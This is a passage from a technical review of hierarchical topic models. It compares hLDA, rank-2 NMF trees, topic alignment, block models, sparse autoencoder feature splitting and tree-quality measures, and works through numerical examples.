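| Lenta (10 labels) | Second | 6–11 | 6–11 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Lenta (10 labels) | Third | 31–67 | 13–30 | 5–7 | 2–3 |
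| 20 Newsgroups (20 labels) | Second | 288–358 | 81–111 | 6–11 | 3–5 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 labels) | Third | 911–1,402 | 274–334 | 14–18 | 5–9 |
| Web of Science, balanced (7 broad labels) | Second | 482–652 | 68–93 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Web of Science, balanced (33 narrow labels) | Third | 1,751–2,242 | 325–453 | 6–13 | 2–3 |
| Amazon, balanced (6 broad labels) | Second | 108–148 | 23–36 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Amazon, balanced (27 narrow labels) | Third | 561–654 | 108–122 | 5–6 | 3–4 |

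The choice of η mattered far more than the random start. For the Web of Science abstracts, raising η from 0.001 to 0.5 reduced the number of bottom-level topics from about 2,000 to two or three. But runs with the same η also differed widely. With η at 0.01, one run produced 325 bottom-level topics and another produced 453.

Koltcov and colleagues conclude that hLDA is too unstable for practical use and that its topic counts are far from the true ones. A few of the ranges of topic counts do match the labels. The second level for Lenta had 6 to 11 topics at small values of η, and the third level for 20 Newsgroups had 14 to 18 when η was 0.2. These matches occur at different settings and levels, so an analyst without labels would not know which setting or level to trust.

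For the two collections with two-level labels, the labelled topic counts fall between the counts inferred with η = 0.01 and η = 0.2, and the study tested no values in between. An intermediate value might give about the right number of topics, but finding it would require the labels, because neither the likelihood nor the study's quality measure identified a good value of η. The study also did not vary γ.

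Topic counts can't show how much the trees differed. Trees with 325 and 453 leaves might have the same main branches, with the larger one adding many leaves that hold only one or two documents. Two trees with the same number of leaves could group the documents quite differently.

Inferred trees may vary between runs because the text itself leaves the choice between them uncertain, as well as because the search fails. To separate the two causes, we could compare the variation between runs with the variation within one long run. If separate runs settle on different numbers of topics and stay there, the sampler is getting stuck. Restarting the sampler and keeping the best run gives a single tree, but another set of restarts may give a different one.

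### Hierarchical PAM and hARTM

Koltcov and colleagues also tested hierarchical PAM, which lets a topic have several parents, and hierarchical additive regularization of topic models (hARTM). hARTM fits a flat model for each level, then links the levels by writing each parent topic as a mixture of child topics. Its parent topics therefore summarize their children, whereas parent topics in hLDA hold the vocabulary shared across the branches below them.

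Both methods require the analyst to choose the number of topics. Koltcov and colleagues fitted models of many sizes and looked for the lowest Rényi entropy, which they define as

S = −[ln ρ + (1/T) ln P] × T/(T − 1).

Here T is the number of topics at one level. An entry in the topic-word matrix is high if it exceeds one divided by the vocabulary size. The share of high entries is ρ, and P is the average share of a topic's probability that falls on its high entries. The final factor is 2 for two topics and 1.01 for a hundred, regardless of the text, so the formula itself makes models with very few topics look worse.

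| Collection | Human labels | Hierarchical PAM, middle level | hARTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenta | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Web of Science, balanced | 7 and 33 | 10 | 10 and 36–42 |
| Amazon, balanced | 6 and 27 | 6 | 10 and 38 |

For hierarchical PAM, Koltcov and colleagues kept a single bottom-level topic while varying the number of middle topics and η. The table gives the number of middle topics with the lowest entropy at any η. They report errors of about two topics for the flat collections, but the figure for 20 Newsgroups is 10, well below its 20 labels. When they varied the number of bottom-level topics instead, the entropy fluctuated too much on most collections for them to choose a number. They conclude that the method recovers only one level.

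hARTM did better. Its entropy curve had one minimum for each flat collection and two for each collection with two-level labels. Koltcov and colleagues therefore suggest using it to detect whether a collection is hierarchical. Four collections are a small test, and they warn that extensive removal of short and rare words can eliminate the second minimum.

Both minima also came from varying one level while holding the other at a single topic. They suggest two useful sizes for a flat list of topics, such as 10 and about 40, but don't show which of the 40 narrow topics belong under which of the 10 broad ones. The study therefore recovered approximate topic counts for two levels without testing the links between them.

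Koltcov and colleagues call hARTM the most stable of the three methods because the random start hardly affected its entropy. But entropy depends only on how the probabilities are spread, so two runs could have the same entropy but different topics.

### Human labels as a standard

The labelled counts are uncertain. Koltcov and colleagues say that 7 to 10 topics could describe Lenta and 14 to 20 could describe 20 Newsgroups, because some categories are closely related. They also note that human labelling has limited precision and that annotators disagree. The full Web of Science collection has 134 second-level areas and the balanced version has 33, though both have the same seven top-level domains. So the "correct" number of narrow topics depends on how small a category researchers are willing to keep.

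Even calling a collection flat is a judgment. Five of the 20 newsgroups are about computing and two are about sport, so a second level of labels would be easy to defend. The Amazon categories have a different problem, because they classify products while the model is given only the words of the reviews. Customers may complain about late delivery or poor quality in much the same words whether they bought a toy or a shampoo. A delivery topic would therefore reflect a real pattern in the text, but comparing it with the labels would count it as an error.

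The labels also put each document in one category, whereas a topic model can mix several topics in one document. No label corresponds to hLDA's root topic, which contains function words.

Human categories are still useful evidence, especially if we compare documents instead of counts. We could check whether documents with the same label follow the same path, and whether related labels share a branch. Mimno and colleagues came closer to this when they measured how well a word's super-topic predicted the journal it came from.

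### Extra clusters, even with unlimited data

More text would not necessarily determine the number of branches, at least in a simpler model related to hLDA, the Dirichlet process mixture. This model assigns data points to tables by the Chinese restaurant process and gives each table its own distribution. Its concentration parameter plays the same role as γ. Researchers often use the number of occupied tables to estimate how many components the data came from. The estimate is consistent if the posterior probability of the true number approaches one as the data grow.

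Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied a mixture of normal distributions applied to data from a single normal distribution. The model had the correct variance and a concentration parameter of 1, yet the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero as the sample grows.

We can see why by counting the ways to split off a single point. With 1,000 points, the prior probability that they all share one table is 1/1,000. The probability that one particular point sits alone while the rest share a table is 1/(1,000 × 999). Any of the 1,000 points could be the one left out, so the total probability of such a split is 1/999, slightly more than the probability of no split. The data provide little evidence against such a split, because it is hard to tell from a single number which distribution produced it. In a large sample, giving a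 point its own cluster reduces the probability of the data by a factor of at most about 1.4.

As data are added, any particular point becomes less likely to split off into its own cluster, but there are more points that could, and the two effects cancel. This alone keeps the posterior probability of a single cluster from approaching 1. Splitting off clusters of two points, three points and so on adds further possibilities whose total weight grows without limit, so the probability of a single cluster falls to zero.

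Miller and Harrison (2013) prove a more general theorem in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, covering any finite number of components and many kinds of data, including word counts. If the concentration parameter is fixed, the posterior probability of the true number of components does not converge to one, though it need not fall to zero in every case. In their simulation with four components, a typical sample had four large clusters and two tiny ones. They object to using the model's number of clusters to estimate the number of components, but they don't consider the inconsistency a defect of the model, which can estimate the overall distribution very well.

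### A prior on the concentration parameter

In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) show that inferring the concentration parameter can solve the problem. They prove that with a prior on this parameter, and under certain conditions, the posterior probability of the true number of clusters approaches one. If the parameter is fixed, inference about the number of clusters is still inconsistent for the same data.

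A large sample with only a few clusters is evidence for a small concentration parameter. As the data grow, the parameter's posterior shrinks toward zero, which makes extra clusters less probable. The shrinkage is slow because the prior's penalty for one extra cluster grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size, so going from a thousand data points to a million only doubles the penalty.

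The conditions are also demanding. Each component must produce values within a limited range that doesn't overlap with any other component's, and the model must have exactly the right form for each component. Ascolani and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch will probably make the number of clusters grow without limit, because it takes more and more clusters to reproduce the true distribution. Real documents never match a topic model exactly, so a prior on γ is unlikely to guarantee the right number of branches.

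Nobody appears to have proved either result for nested processes. The theorems of Chakraborty and colleagues cover only trees with a finite number of paths. The inconsistency should carry over in one simple case. Chen and colleagues point out that a two-level hLDA tree becomes a Dirichlet process mixture when the root's weight is close to zero. If all documents also have the same length, each one is a single observation of word counts, and Miller and Harrison's theorem should apply.

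In a larger tree, every node has its own restaurant, so the same tendency to split off documents probably exists at every node. But documents on different branches also share topics higher in the tree, and the existing proofs don't cover this sharing. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) separates Miller and Harrison's argument into two conditions, one on the prior over groupings and one on the data. A proof for hLDA would need versions of both conditions that work for trees.

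The number of extra branches in a real corpus also depends on how much text each document has at the level where it might split off. Suppose a bottom-level topic is spread evenly over 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000. Each of those words has probability 1/50 under that topic. If the document starts its own topic instead, a word that has not yet appeared in that topic has probability at most 1/1,000. With ten different words, splitting off therefore makes the text at least 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) times less probable. With one word, it makes the text only 20 times less probable, and with no words it makes no difference. The least reliable branches in an hLDA tree are therefore likely to be those whose documents have few words at the bottom level.

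## Trees built by comparing or splitting models of different sizes

hLDA infers the tree and the topics together, which makes it slow and leaves its branches sensitive to the settings. An analyst can instead fit simpler models and build a hierarchy from the results. One approach divides the documents in two, then divides each half, and so on. Another fits flat models with different numbers of topics and works out which broad topics correspond to which narrow ones. These methods are fast, but they may also arrange topics in a hierarchy when the corpus has none.

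### Splitting the documents in two

Kuang and Park (2013), in *Fast Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Document Clustering*, factor the documents into only two topics at a time. They look for nonnegative matrices A and W that minimize the squared difference between AW and the word counts, without requiring the columns to sum to one. Here is a small corpus that two topics fit exactly:

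| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| game | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| puck | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| vote | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| senate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight of sport | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight of politics | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The sport topic is two thirds "game" and one third "puck", and the politics topic is two thirds "vote" and one third "senate". The program assigns each document to the topic with the larger weight, so documents 1 and 2 go to sport and the other two go to politics. It then factors each group of documents separately.

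Document 2 is one third politics, but the program leaves it out of the politics branch. When the program factors documents 1 and 2 by themselves, the same two topics fit exactly again, so a politics topic can appear under sport. Kuang and Park list assigning each document to a single branch as a shortcoming.

To find A and W, the program alternates between them, solving for one matrix while holding the other fixed. Each step is easy because there are only two topics. For each document, the program computes the best weights, allowing negative values, and keeps them if neither is negative. Otherwise, it tries each topic alone and keeps the one that fits better. For example, if the current topics have values of (2, 1) and (1, 2) for "game" and "vote", and a document has counts of (3, 0), the unrestricted weights are 2 and −1. The program therefore uses only the first topic, with a weight of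 1.2.

The program also has to decide which leaf to split next. It tries a split on every leaf and compares the leaf's ranking of words with the rankings in its two possible children. A word that ranks i-th in the leaf, i₁-th in one child and i₂-th in the other has a gain of

log(V − i + 1) / log(V − max(i₁, i₂) + 1),

where V is the vocabulary size. With 1,000 words, the leaf's top word has a gain of about 1.0 if it ranks first in one child and second in the other, but 1.5 if it ranks first in one and 900th in the other. (As printed, the formula divides by zero for the last word in either child's list, so software must handle that word differently.) Each child's score is a weighted sum of these gains, with the most weight on its own top words, divided by the largest value the sum could have. The leaf's score is the product of the two.

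A leaf therefore scores well if its top words divide cleanly between the children. In one example from Kuang and Park, a leaf whose top words are "shares", "stock" and "company" could split into a topic about acquisitions and another about stocks. If one child is at least nine times larger than the other, and the smaller child has a low enough score, the program sets the smaller child's documents aside as outliers and tries the split again. After three failed attempts, it puts those documents back and never splits that leaf.

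Splitting stops when the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. Kuang and Park mention that a minimum score could end the process instead, but in their experiments on labelled collections they set the maximum to the number of labelled categories.

The method took 7 minutes on about 765,000 Reuters news articles, compared with 6.5 hours for a flat factorization. Most of the time saved comes from splitting, since the same procedure with an older two-topic solver took only 12.5 minutes. In *Fast Clustering and Topic Modeling Based on Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2015), Kuang, Drake and Park later found 80 topics in 4.1 million Wikipedia articles in about 50 minutes, roughly 20 times faster than LDA.

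Kuang and Park checked the clusters by stopping the tree at each number of leaves and comparing the leaves with human labels. They measured the match with normalized mutual information, which is zero for unrelated groupings and one for identical ones. The tree generally matched the labels better than a flat factorization did, especially for narrower categories. But on Cora, a collection of 29,169 computer science papers in 70 categories, Kuang and colleagues found that the tree did worse than both flat factorization and LDA.

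They then kept the leaf topics, discarded the tree, and let every document mix all of these topics. This flat version matched the labels better than the tree in almost every test and did best of all on Cora. Splitting therefore seems a good way to find topics even when the branches are of little use. *DC-NMF*, by Du, Kuang and colleagues, also builds the binary tree as a step toward a flat factorization.

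### Binary trees from flat topics

Every split produces two children, so the tree is always binary. Suppose a corpus has three unrelated topics that share no words, and every document is about one topic. Ignoring sampling noise, the best two-topic fit reproduces the two topics with the largest total of squared counts and gives the third topic's documents zero weight on both. A tie-breaking rule then decides which side those documents join. The next split separates them from the topic they joined, so the three leaves are correct, but nothing in the corpus supports the branch that grouped those two topics.

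The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of topics. Ten topics can be arranged as the leaves of a binary tree in 34,459,425 ways, and if the topics are unrelated, nothing in the corpus favors any one of them. Kuang and Park averaged their quality scores over repeated random starts, but those averages don't show whether each run produced the same branches.

Real subjects can also divide in more than one way. Kuang and colleagues applied the method to 954 car reviews and got branches for commercial and regular vehicles, cheap and luxury cars, and sedans and SUVs. The leaves included compact SUVs and luxury SUVs. Price and body type are separate properties, so a tree that splits by price first has to repeat the SUV topic, and one that splits by body type first has to repeat the luxury topic. The split that scores better on the words goes on top, but this doesn't mean that its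 property is more general.

### Aligning topics across models

Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul (2021), in *Multiscale Analysis of Count Data through Topic Alignment*, fit separate LDA models with different numbers of topics, K, then link their topics. They developed the method for bacterial counts, with samples in place of documents and genetic variants in place of words. Because each model is fit to the whole corpus, a mistake in a small model can't restrict the larger ones.

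They propose two ways to measure the links. Product alignment multiplies two topics' weights in each document and adds up the results. For example, suppose a two-topic model gives sport weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three documents, and politics the rest. A three-topic model gives hockey 0.9, 0 and 0, baseball 0, 0.8 and 0.1, and politics 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The links are:

| | Hockey | Baseball | Politics, K = 3 |
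|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Politics, K = 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Transport alignment moves the total weight of each topic in one model to the topics of another. It chooses how much to move between each pair of topics so that the total difference in word probabilities, weighted by the amount moved, is as small as possible. These amounts are the links between topics. Transport alignment is less likely than product alignment to link topics that share documents but no words, such as hockey and sports injuries.

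Fukuyama and colleagues summarize the links in three ways:

- **Paths.** Each topic in the largest model starts its own path, and every topic in a smaller model joins the path of the later topic it matches best. In the example, sport joins hockey's path.
- **Coherence.** This is high when a topic has strong, exclusive links to the other topics on its path. (It has nothing to do with the coherence of a topic's top words.)
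- **Refinement.** This is high when a topic's descendants have no other strong parent.

To calculate refinement, take each link from the topic and multiply its share of the topic's outgoing links by its share of the descendant's incoming links. Add up these products for each larger model, average the sums over those models, and multiply by the number of topics in the topic's own model. For sport, this gives

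2 × (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.72 + 0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 1.44.

A score of 1 means all links are equal, as they would be without any topic structure. The maximum here is 2, which occurs when no descendant has a second parent.

Fukuyama and colleagues tested these measures on 200 simulated data sets, each with five flat topics, 250 samples and 1,000 variants. They fitted models with two to ten topics, using the correct Dirichlet parameters. The number of paths rose to five and then mostly stayed there, although transport alignment sometimes found as many as eight paths in models with nine topics. In models with more than five topics, some topics had low coherence and refinement, a sign that they were probably spurious. When the data had no topics, the number of paths kept rising, coherence stayed near zero and refinement stayed near one.

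A plateau in the number of paths is therefore useful evidence that further splits aren't real. The count at the largest K is uninformative because every topic there has its own path by definition. But for models with fewer than five topics, refinement remained high because the broad topics were parents of the true ones. The true topics were flat, so high refinement doesn't show that a corpus has a hierarchy. Fukuyama and colleagues suggest that topics with high refinement can sometimes be read as a taxonomy. To support that reading, we would also want to know whether the same narrow topics merge in new samples.

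They also simulated data in which two of the five bacterial communities came in two versions each, with the versions differing in 230 of the 1,000 species. In the example they show, the five-topic model merged the versions, the six-topic model began to separate one pair, and the seven-topic model separated both. Prediction of new samples levelled off at five topics, so the usual way of choosing K would have missed the real subdivision that comparing the models revealed.

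In real vaginal samples from 135 pregnant people, the number of paths had a small plateau at about 12. Ten of the 12 topics looked stable, while two had low coherence and may have been noise. In a seven-topic model, four topics were each dominated by a different *Lactobacillus* species, which agrees with the usual classification, and the other three divided that classification's remaining category. Two of those three had low coherence but high refinement, and in larger models they separated into more specific communities.

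Fukuyama and colleagues don't offer a theoretical guarantee for any of these measures, but their method is quick to try. On part of the same data, fitting and aligning 15 LDA models took 20 to 25 seconds, while fitting one hLDA model took nearly a minute. The single-path rule also made hLDA repeat some communities on different branches.

### Levels that shorten the description

Gerlach and colleagues let the data influence the number of levels. Their hierarchical stochastic block model treats a corpus as a network, with one link between a document and a word for each time the word occurs in that document. It groups words that appear in similar documents and documents that contain similar words, then combines these groups into larger ones.

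They choose among models by description length, which is −ln P, where P is the joint probability of the links and the groups. More groups usually fit the links better, but they take more information to specify. If one model's description is shorter than another's by Δ, that model is e^Δ times as probable, provided neither was favoured beforehand. A hierarchy with one level is a special case, so the method can return a flat model.

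We can use their formula to see when an upper level is worthwhile. Suppose there are four groups of words, four groups of documents and 1,000 word occurrences. A flat model has to specify how the occurrences are divided among the 16 combinations of word group and document group. A two-level model first pairs up the groups, describes the resulting 2 × 2 table, and then fills in the details. The relevant parts of the description lengths are:

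| How the words occur | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Every word group is equally common in every document group | 79 | 88 |
| Two sport groups and two politics groups, with no words shared between sport and politics | 79 | 63 |
| Four unrelated topics, each with its own words and documents | 79 | 63 |

(The last two rows assume that both halves of the corpus have 500 occurrences.) The formula correctly rejects an upper level when words are spread evenly. But four unrelated topics benefit from an upper level just as much as two pairs of related ones, because any pairing shortens the description of which combinations are empty. The two-level description of the unrelated topics is favoured by e¹⁶, or about nine million to one, even though three different pairings are equally good, so the method can impose arbitrary branches on flat topics.

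In their tests on artificial text generated by LDA, Gerlach and colleagues restricted their model to one level, so those tests don't show how often it would come out flat without that restriction. On real text, they compared the full hierarchical model with LDA at four numbers of topics. The table gives description lengths in thousands, with the best LDA result for each corpus.

| Corpus | Documents | LDA | Block model | Document groups found |
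|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 10,000 | 1,038 | 963 | 365 |
| Reuters | 1,000 | 464 | 341 | 54 |
| Web of Science | 1,000 | 531 | 427 | 16 |
| *New York Times* | 1,000 | 1,659 | 1,449 | 124 |
| PLoS ONE | 1,000 | 9,348 | 8,476 | 897 |

The block model gave a shorter description every time, but part of its advantage comes from grouping documents, which LDA doesn't do. A comparison with a one-level block model would show how much the upper levels contribute. The PLoS ONE result has nearly one group for every document, so the best description isn't necessarily a useful summary.

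Gerlach and colleagues examined the hierarchy in a smaller example with 63 Wikipedia articles on chemical physics, experimental physics and computational biology. The model has to separate words from documents. Below that split, it divided the articles into physics and biology, and the words into physics, biology and function words, without a stop-word list.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, much as they choose the number of topics in a topic model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. This is feature splitting, and it looks like a new level in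 a tree. In feature absorption, by contrast, the broad latent remains. Enlarging a dictionary can also add new features. In another example, a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines feature splitting in text embeddings and introduces feature families, which it constructs by graph-based clustering. Feature splitting and feature families need different evidence. Splitting is a relationship between dictionaries of different sizes, whereas a cluster of related latents need not have a parent and could consist of several equally specific features.

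To test what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved latents between autoencoders, a method they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. If adding a latent from the larger dictionary reduces the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error, the latent provides information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the stitched autoencoder is probably representing the same thing twice.

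Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on the cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On GPT-2, they classified a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose this threshold by looking at the data, but a simple case gives almost the same number. Suppose a latent in the larger dictionary reproduces a vector of length one exactly, while the smaller dictionary approximates it with a latent at similarity c. The squared error is 1 − c² before adding the new latent and c² afterwards, so adding it helps only if c is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The threshold isn't universal, though, since they used 0.4 for Gemma.

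Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. They went from 768 latents to 12,288, doubling the number at each step. Adding the novel latents and swapping the connected groups both improved reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing some features altogether, even in broader form.

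The connected groups did not always look like branches of a tree either. Some contained one latent from the smaller dictionary that had split into two. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary closely matched several from the smaller one, which suggests that it combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so the same square activates only one.

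The sparsity penalty is lower for the larger set. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and every direction has length one, the two separate latents have activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single blue-square latent gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so a large enough dictionary can lower its loss by learning combinations. "Blue square" then has two parents, blue and square, just as a luxury SUV belongs under both luxury cars and SUVs.

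These comparisons are between directions, and similar directions don't guarantee that one latent fires only when the other does. Dictionaries of different sizes can also differ because of their random starts. To measure the effect of size, we would need to compare the number of novel latents with the number found between dictionaries of equal size.

Leask and colleagues also trained autoencoders, which they call meta-SAEs, on the dictionary directions of another autoencoder to see whether its latents could be broken down further. One latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, and such parts often resembled latents in smaller dictionaries. They conclude that simply enlarging a dictionary is unlikely to produce one correct set of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task.

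## Quality measures and the neural and hyperbolic models judged by them

Newer hierarchical topic models use neural networks, and their developers compare them mainly by scoring the topic trees they produce. In 2021, *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach* pointed out that no generally accepted measure of the relation between parent and child topics existed, and that few public collections had hierarchical labels. Researchers have proposed several measures of this relation, but these give high scores to different kinds of tree.

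### Words that occur together

A common version of topic coherence uses normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words u and v,

NPMI(u, v) = log[P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))] / −log P(u, v),

where P(u) is the probability that a document contains u, and P(u, v) is the probability that it contains both. Suppose "puck" occurs in 10% of articles, "ice" in 20%, and both in 8%. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in only 2%, so their NPMI is log 4 / −log 0.08, or about 0.55. Unrelated words score zero, words that never meet score −1, and words that only occur together score 1. A topic's coherence is the average over all pairs of its top words.

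This does not measure the tree's structure, so Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Tree-Structured Topic Modeling with Nonparametric Neural Variational Inference*, extended it to links between topics. Their cross-level coherence pairs each top word of the parent topic with each top word of the child and averages the NPMI of the pairs, excluding words in both lists.

The NPMI of two words depends on what else is in the collection. Suppose half the articles are about hockey and contain "puck", half are about baseball and don't, and all of them contain "game". The NPMI of the two words is zero, because "game" is present whether or not "puck" is. If we double the collection by adding politics articles that contain neither word, "game" occurs in half the articles, "puck" in a quarter, and both in a quarter, so the NPMI rises to 0.5. The link between the sport and hockey topics now scores much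 higher, although neither topic has changed. For the same reason, a root topic made of words that occur in every document has zero cross-level coherence with its children, even though hLDA is supposed to put such words in the root.

### Two trees for the same articles

Other measures compare the topics' word distributions directly. Hierarchical affinity is the average cosine similarity between a parent p and its children, where

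cos(p, c) = Σ p(w)c(w) / √(Σ p(w)² × Σ c(w)²).

The cosine similarity between two topics is 1 if their word distributions are identical and 0 if they have no words in common. Researchers compare a parent topic's average similarity to its own children with its similarity to the children of other parents, which should be lower. Specialization is one minus the cosine similarity between a topic and the word frequencies of the whole corpus, and it should increase with depth.

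Topic diversity is the number of different words across all the top-word lists, divided by the total length of the lists. Topic uniqueness has a more complicated formula but gives the same number when the lists are equally long. The overlap rate is the share of a parent topic's top words that are also top words of its child.

To see how these measures treat different trees, suppose again that half the articles are about hockey and half about baseball. "Game" and "team" each make up 30% of every article. The remaining 40% is split equally between "puck" and "ice" in hockey articles, and between "bat" and "pitcher" in baseball articles. Two trees fit this text exactly. In a shared-vocabulary tree, the sport topic contains only "game" and "team" and supplies 60% of each article's words. In a summary tree, each article's words all come from a broad hockey or baseball topic, and the sport topic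 is the average of the two.

| Measure | Shared-vocabulary tree | Summary tree |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity of sport to its children | 0 | 0.92 |
| Specialization of sport | 0.10 | 0 |
| Specialization of hockey | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Topic diversity, top two words | 1 | 0.33 |
| Overlap rate, top two words | 0 | 1 |

The summary tree scores much better than the other tree on affinity but worse on diversity and overlap. Since the trees fit the articles equally well, these differences come entirely from our choice of what a parent should contain. Specialization increases with depth in both trees.

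### High affinity through repeated words

The same conflict appears in real results. Chen and colleagues compared four models on 20 Newsgroups, including their own nTSNTM and an earlier neural model, TSNTM. The recursive Chinese restaurant process, an older model, lets a document use any topic in the tree.

| Model | Affinity to own children | Affinity to other topics | Overlap rate | Topic uniqueness | Cross-level coherence |
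|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Recursive restaurant process | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.404 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| TSNTM | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.083 | 0.430 | 0.086 |
| nTSNTM | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.760 | 0.122 |

The recursive process has by far the highest affinity, but 40% of a parent's top words reappear in its child, which Chen and colleagues count as redundancy. hLDA has little affinity, as we should expect from a model that separates parent and child vocabulary. On Reuters news, its parents were slightly less similar to their own children (0.07) than to other topics (0.10). That alone doesn't show that hLDA's links are wrong. Its low cross-level coherence is stronger evidence that they are, because words from the same path should occur in the same documents. However, evenly spread words in the upper topics would also lower this score.

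Low overlap between parent and child topics isn't always better. Eshima and Mochihashi (2023) argue in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model* that the two need some words in common to make sense together. They also found that existing models produced many tiny topics with similar words. On BBC news, for example, hLDA put "film" and "star" among the top words of several sibling topics. To avoid this, their model ihLDA, a relative of hLDA, makes topics shrink more slowly with depth.

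Tree size also affects these scores. Eshima and Mochihashi got 2,108 topics from hLDA on 20 Newsgroups. With ten top words per topic and the 1,995-word vocabulary that Chen and colleagues used, a tree with that many topics could not have a uniqueness above 0.1. Discarding small topics can change the scores just as much. When Eshima and Mochihashi removed topics with fewer than 100 words from a deep ihLDA tree for 20 Newsgroups, the number of topics fell from 203 to 67. Uniqueness rose from 0.51 to 0.76 and overlap fell from 0.38 to 0.12, although the fitted model had not changed.

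### Human readers and labelled categories

Researchers rely on automatic coherence partly because it agrees with human judgments. *Tree-Structured Neural Topic Model* (Isonuma, Mori and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TSNTM, cites earlier studies finding that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can interpret topics, and that NPMI ranks topics much as human annotators do. In word intrusion, a common human test, readers try to pick out one word from elsewhere that has been mixed in with a topic's top words. If they can't, the topic probably has no clear subject.

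These tests cover only single topics, so readers could recognize hockey and cooking as clear topics even if the tree placed cooking under hockey. To test the link, we could show people a parent and several other topics and ask which one is not its child. A language model could answer the same question for thousands of links, though we would need to check a sample of its answers against people's. People and the model would both draw on what they already know about the subjects, so they might approve a sensible link that the corpus doesn't support.

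Eshima and Mochihashi report that ihLDA also did better in a crowdsourced evaluation of topic quality. For TSNTM, nTSNTM and the later models discussed below, the evidence for the links consists of automatic scores and example trees.

Sometimes a model's developers judge its links themselves. *A Novel Document Generation Process for Topic Detection* (2017) compares the nHDP with a hierarchical latent tree model on a collection about artificial intelligence. The paper describes the nHDP's topics as meaningful but the relationships among them as less so. The latent tree model put recurrent neural networks under "neural network" rather than "deep learning" because papers about them use phrases such as "hidden layer" more often than "convolution". This placement fairly describes which words occur together, though an expert might object to it as a classification of the field.

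Labelled documents provide a check that doesn't depend on the topics' word lists. To calculate purity, we give each cluster of documents its most common label and count the share of documents that have the label of their cluster. Normalized mutual information corrects for some of the agreement that purity gives away. For example, suppose one cluster has four sport articles and one politics article, and another has the reverse. Purity is 0.8, but normalized mutual information is only 0.28. (Putting every document in its own cluster would give perfect purity.)

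If the labels have only one level, neither score tests the tree, because moving hockey from sport to politics would not change which documents are in the hockey cluster.

### Trees inside a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder learns to compress each document and reconstruct it. One network takes the word counts and produces a probability distribution over short vectors. The model draws a vector from this distribution, converts it into topic weights, and uses those weights to predict the words. Once trained, it can estimate a new document's weights in one pass, whereas Gibbs sampling updates them repeatedly.

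Isonuma and colleagues used this method to fit a tree. As in the nHDP, each word can take its own path through the tree. The model gives topic k a hidden vector

hₖ = tanh(W₁h_parent + W₂h_sibling),

computed from the vectors of its parent and its previous sibling. It then breaks off a fraction σ(hₖ · x) of the parent's remaining weight for topic k, where σ converts any number into one between zero and one. The same two matrices, W₁ and W₂, work for every topic, so the tree can grow without needing a new matrix for each branch.

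The size of the tree still depends on a setting. If a topic above the bottom level accounts for more than 5% of the words in the corpus, the program adds a child to it. If a topic and all its descendants account for less than 5%, the program removes them. Branches at the same level don't overlap, so pruning leaves at most 20 topics on each level in any corpus.

The model also makes deeper topics more specific by design. To turn a topic's scores for words into probabilities, it divides them by τ^(1/l), where l is the level and τ is 10, and then exponentiates. The same 10-point gap between two words' scores makes the higher-scoring word 2.7 times as probable as the other at the root, 24 times at the second level and 104 times at the third. Increasing specialization with depth is therefore weak evidence that the model has found general and specific subjects in the text.

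Topics don't always become more specialized at deeper levels. Isonuma and colleagues found roughly the same trend for TSNTM as for hLDA, but when Chen and colleagues tested TSNTM, its second-level topics were more specialized than its third-level ones.

Isonuma and colleagues compared TSNTM with hLDA and a flat neural model on 20 Newsgroups and on Amazon reviews of laptop bags. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

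| Model | NPMI, newsgroups | NPMI, Amazon | Perplexity, newsgroups | Perplexity, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat neural model | 0.201 | 0.102 | 931 | 472 |
| hLDA | 0.198 | 0.112 | 681 | 303 |
| TSNTM | 0.220 | 0.121 | 886 | 460 |

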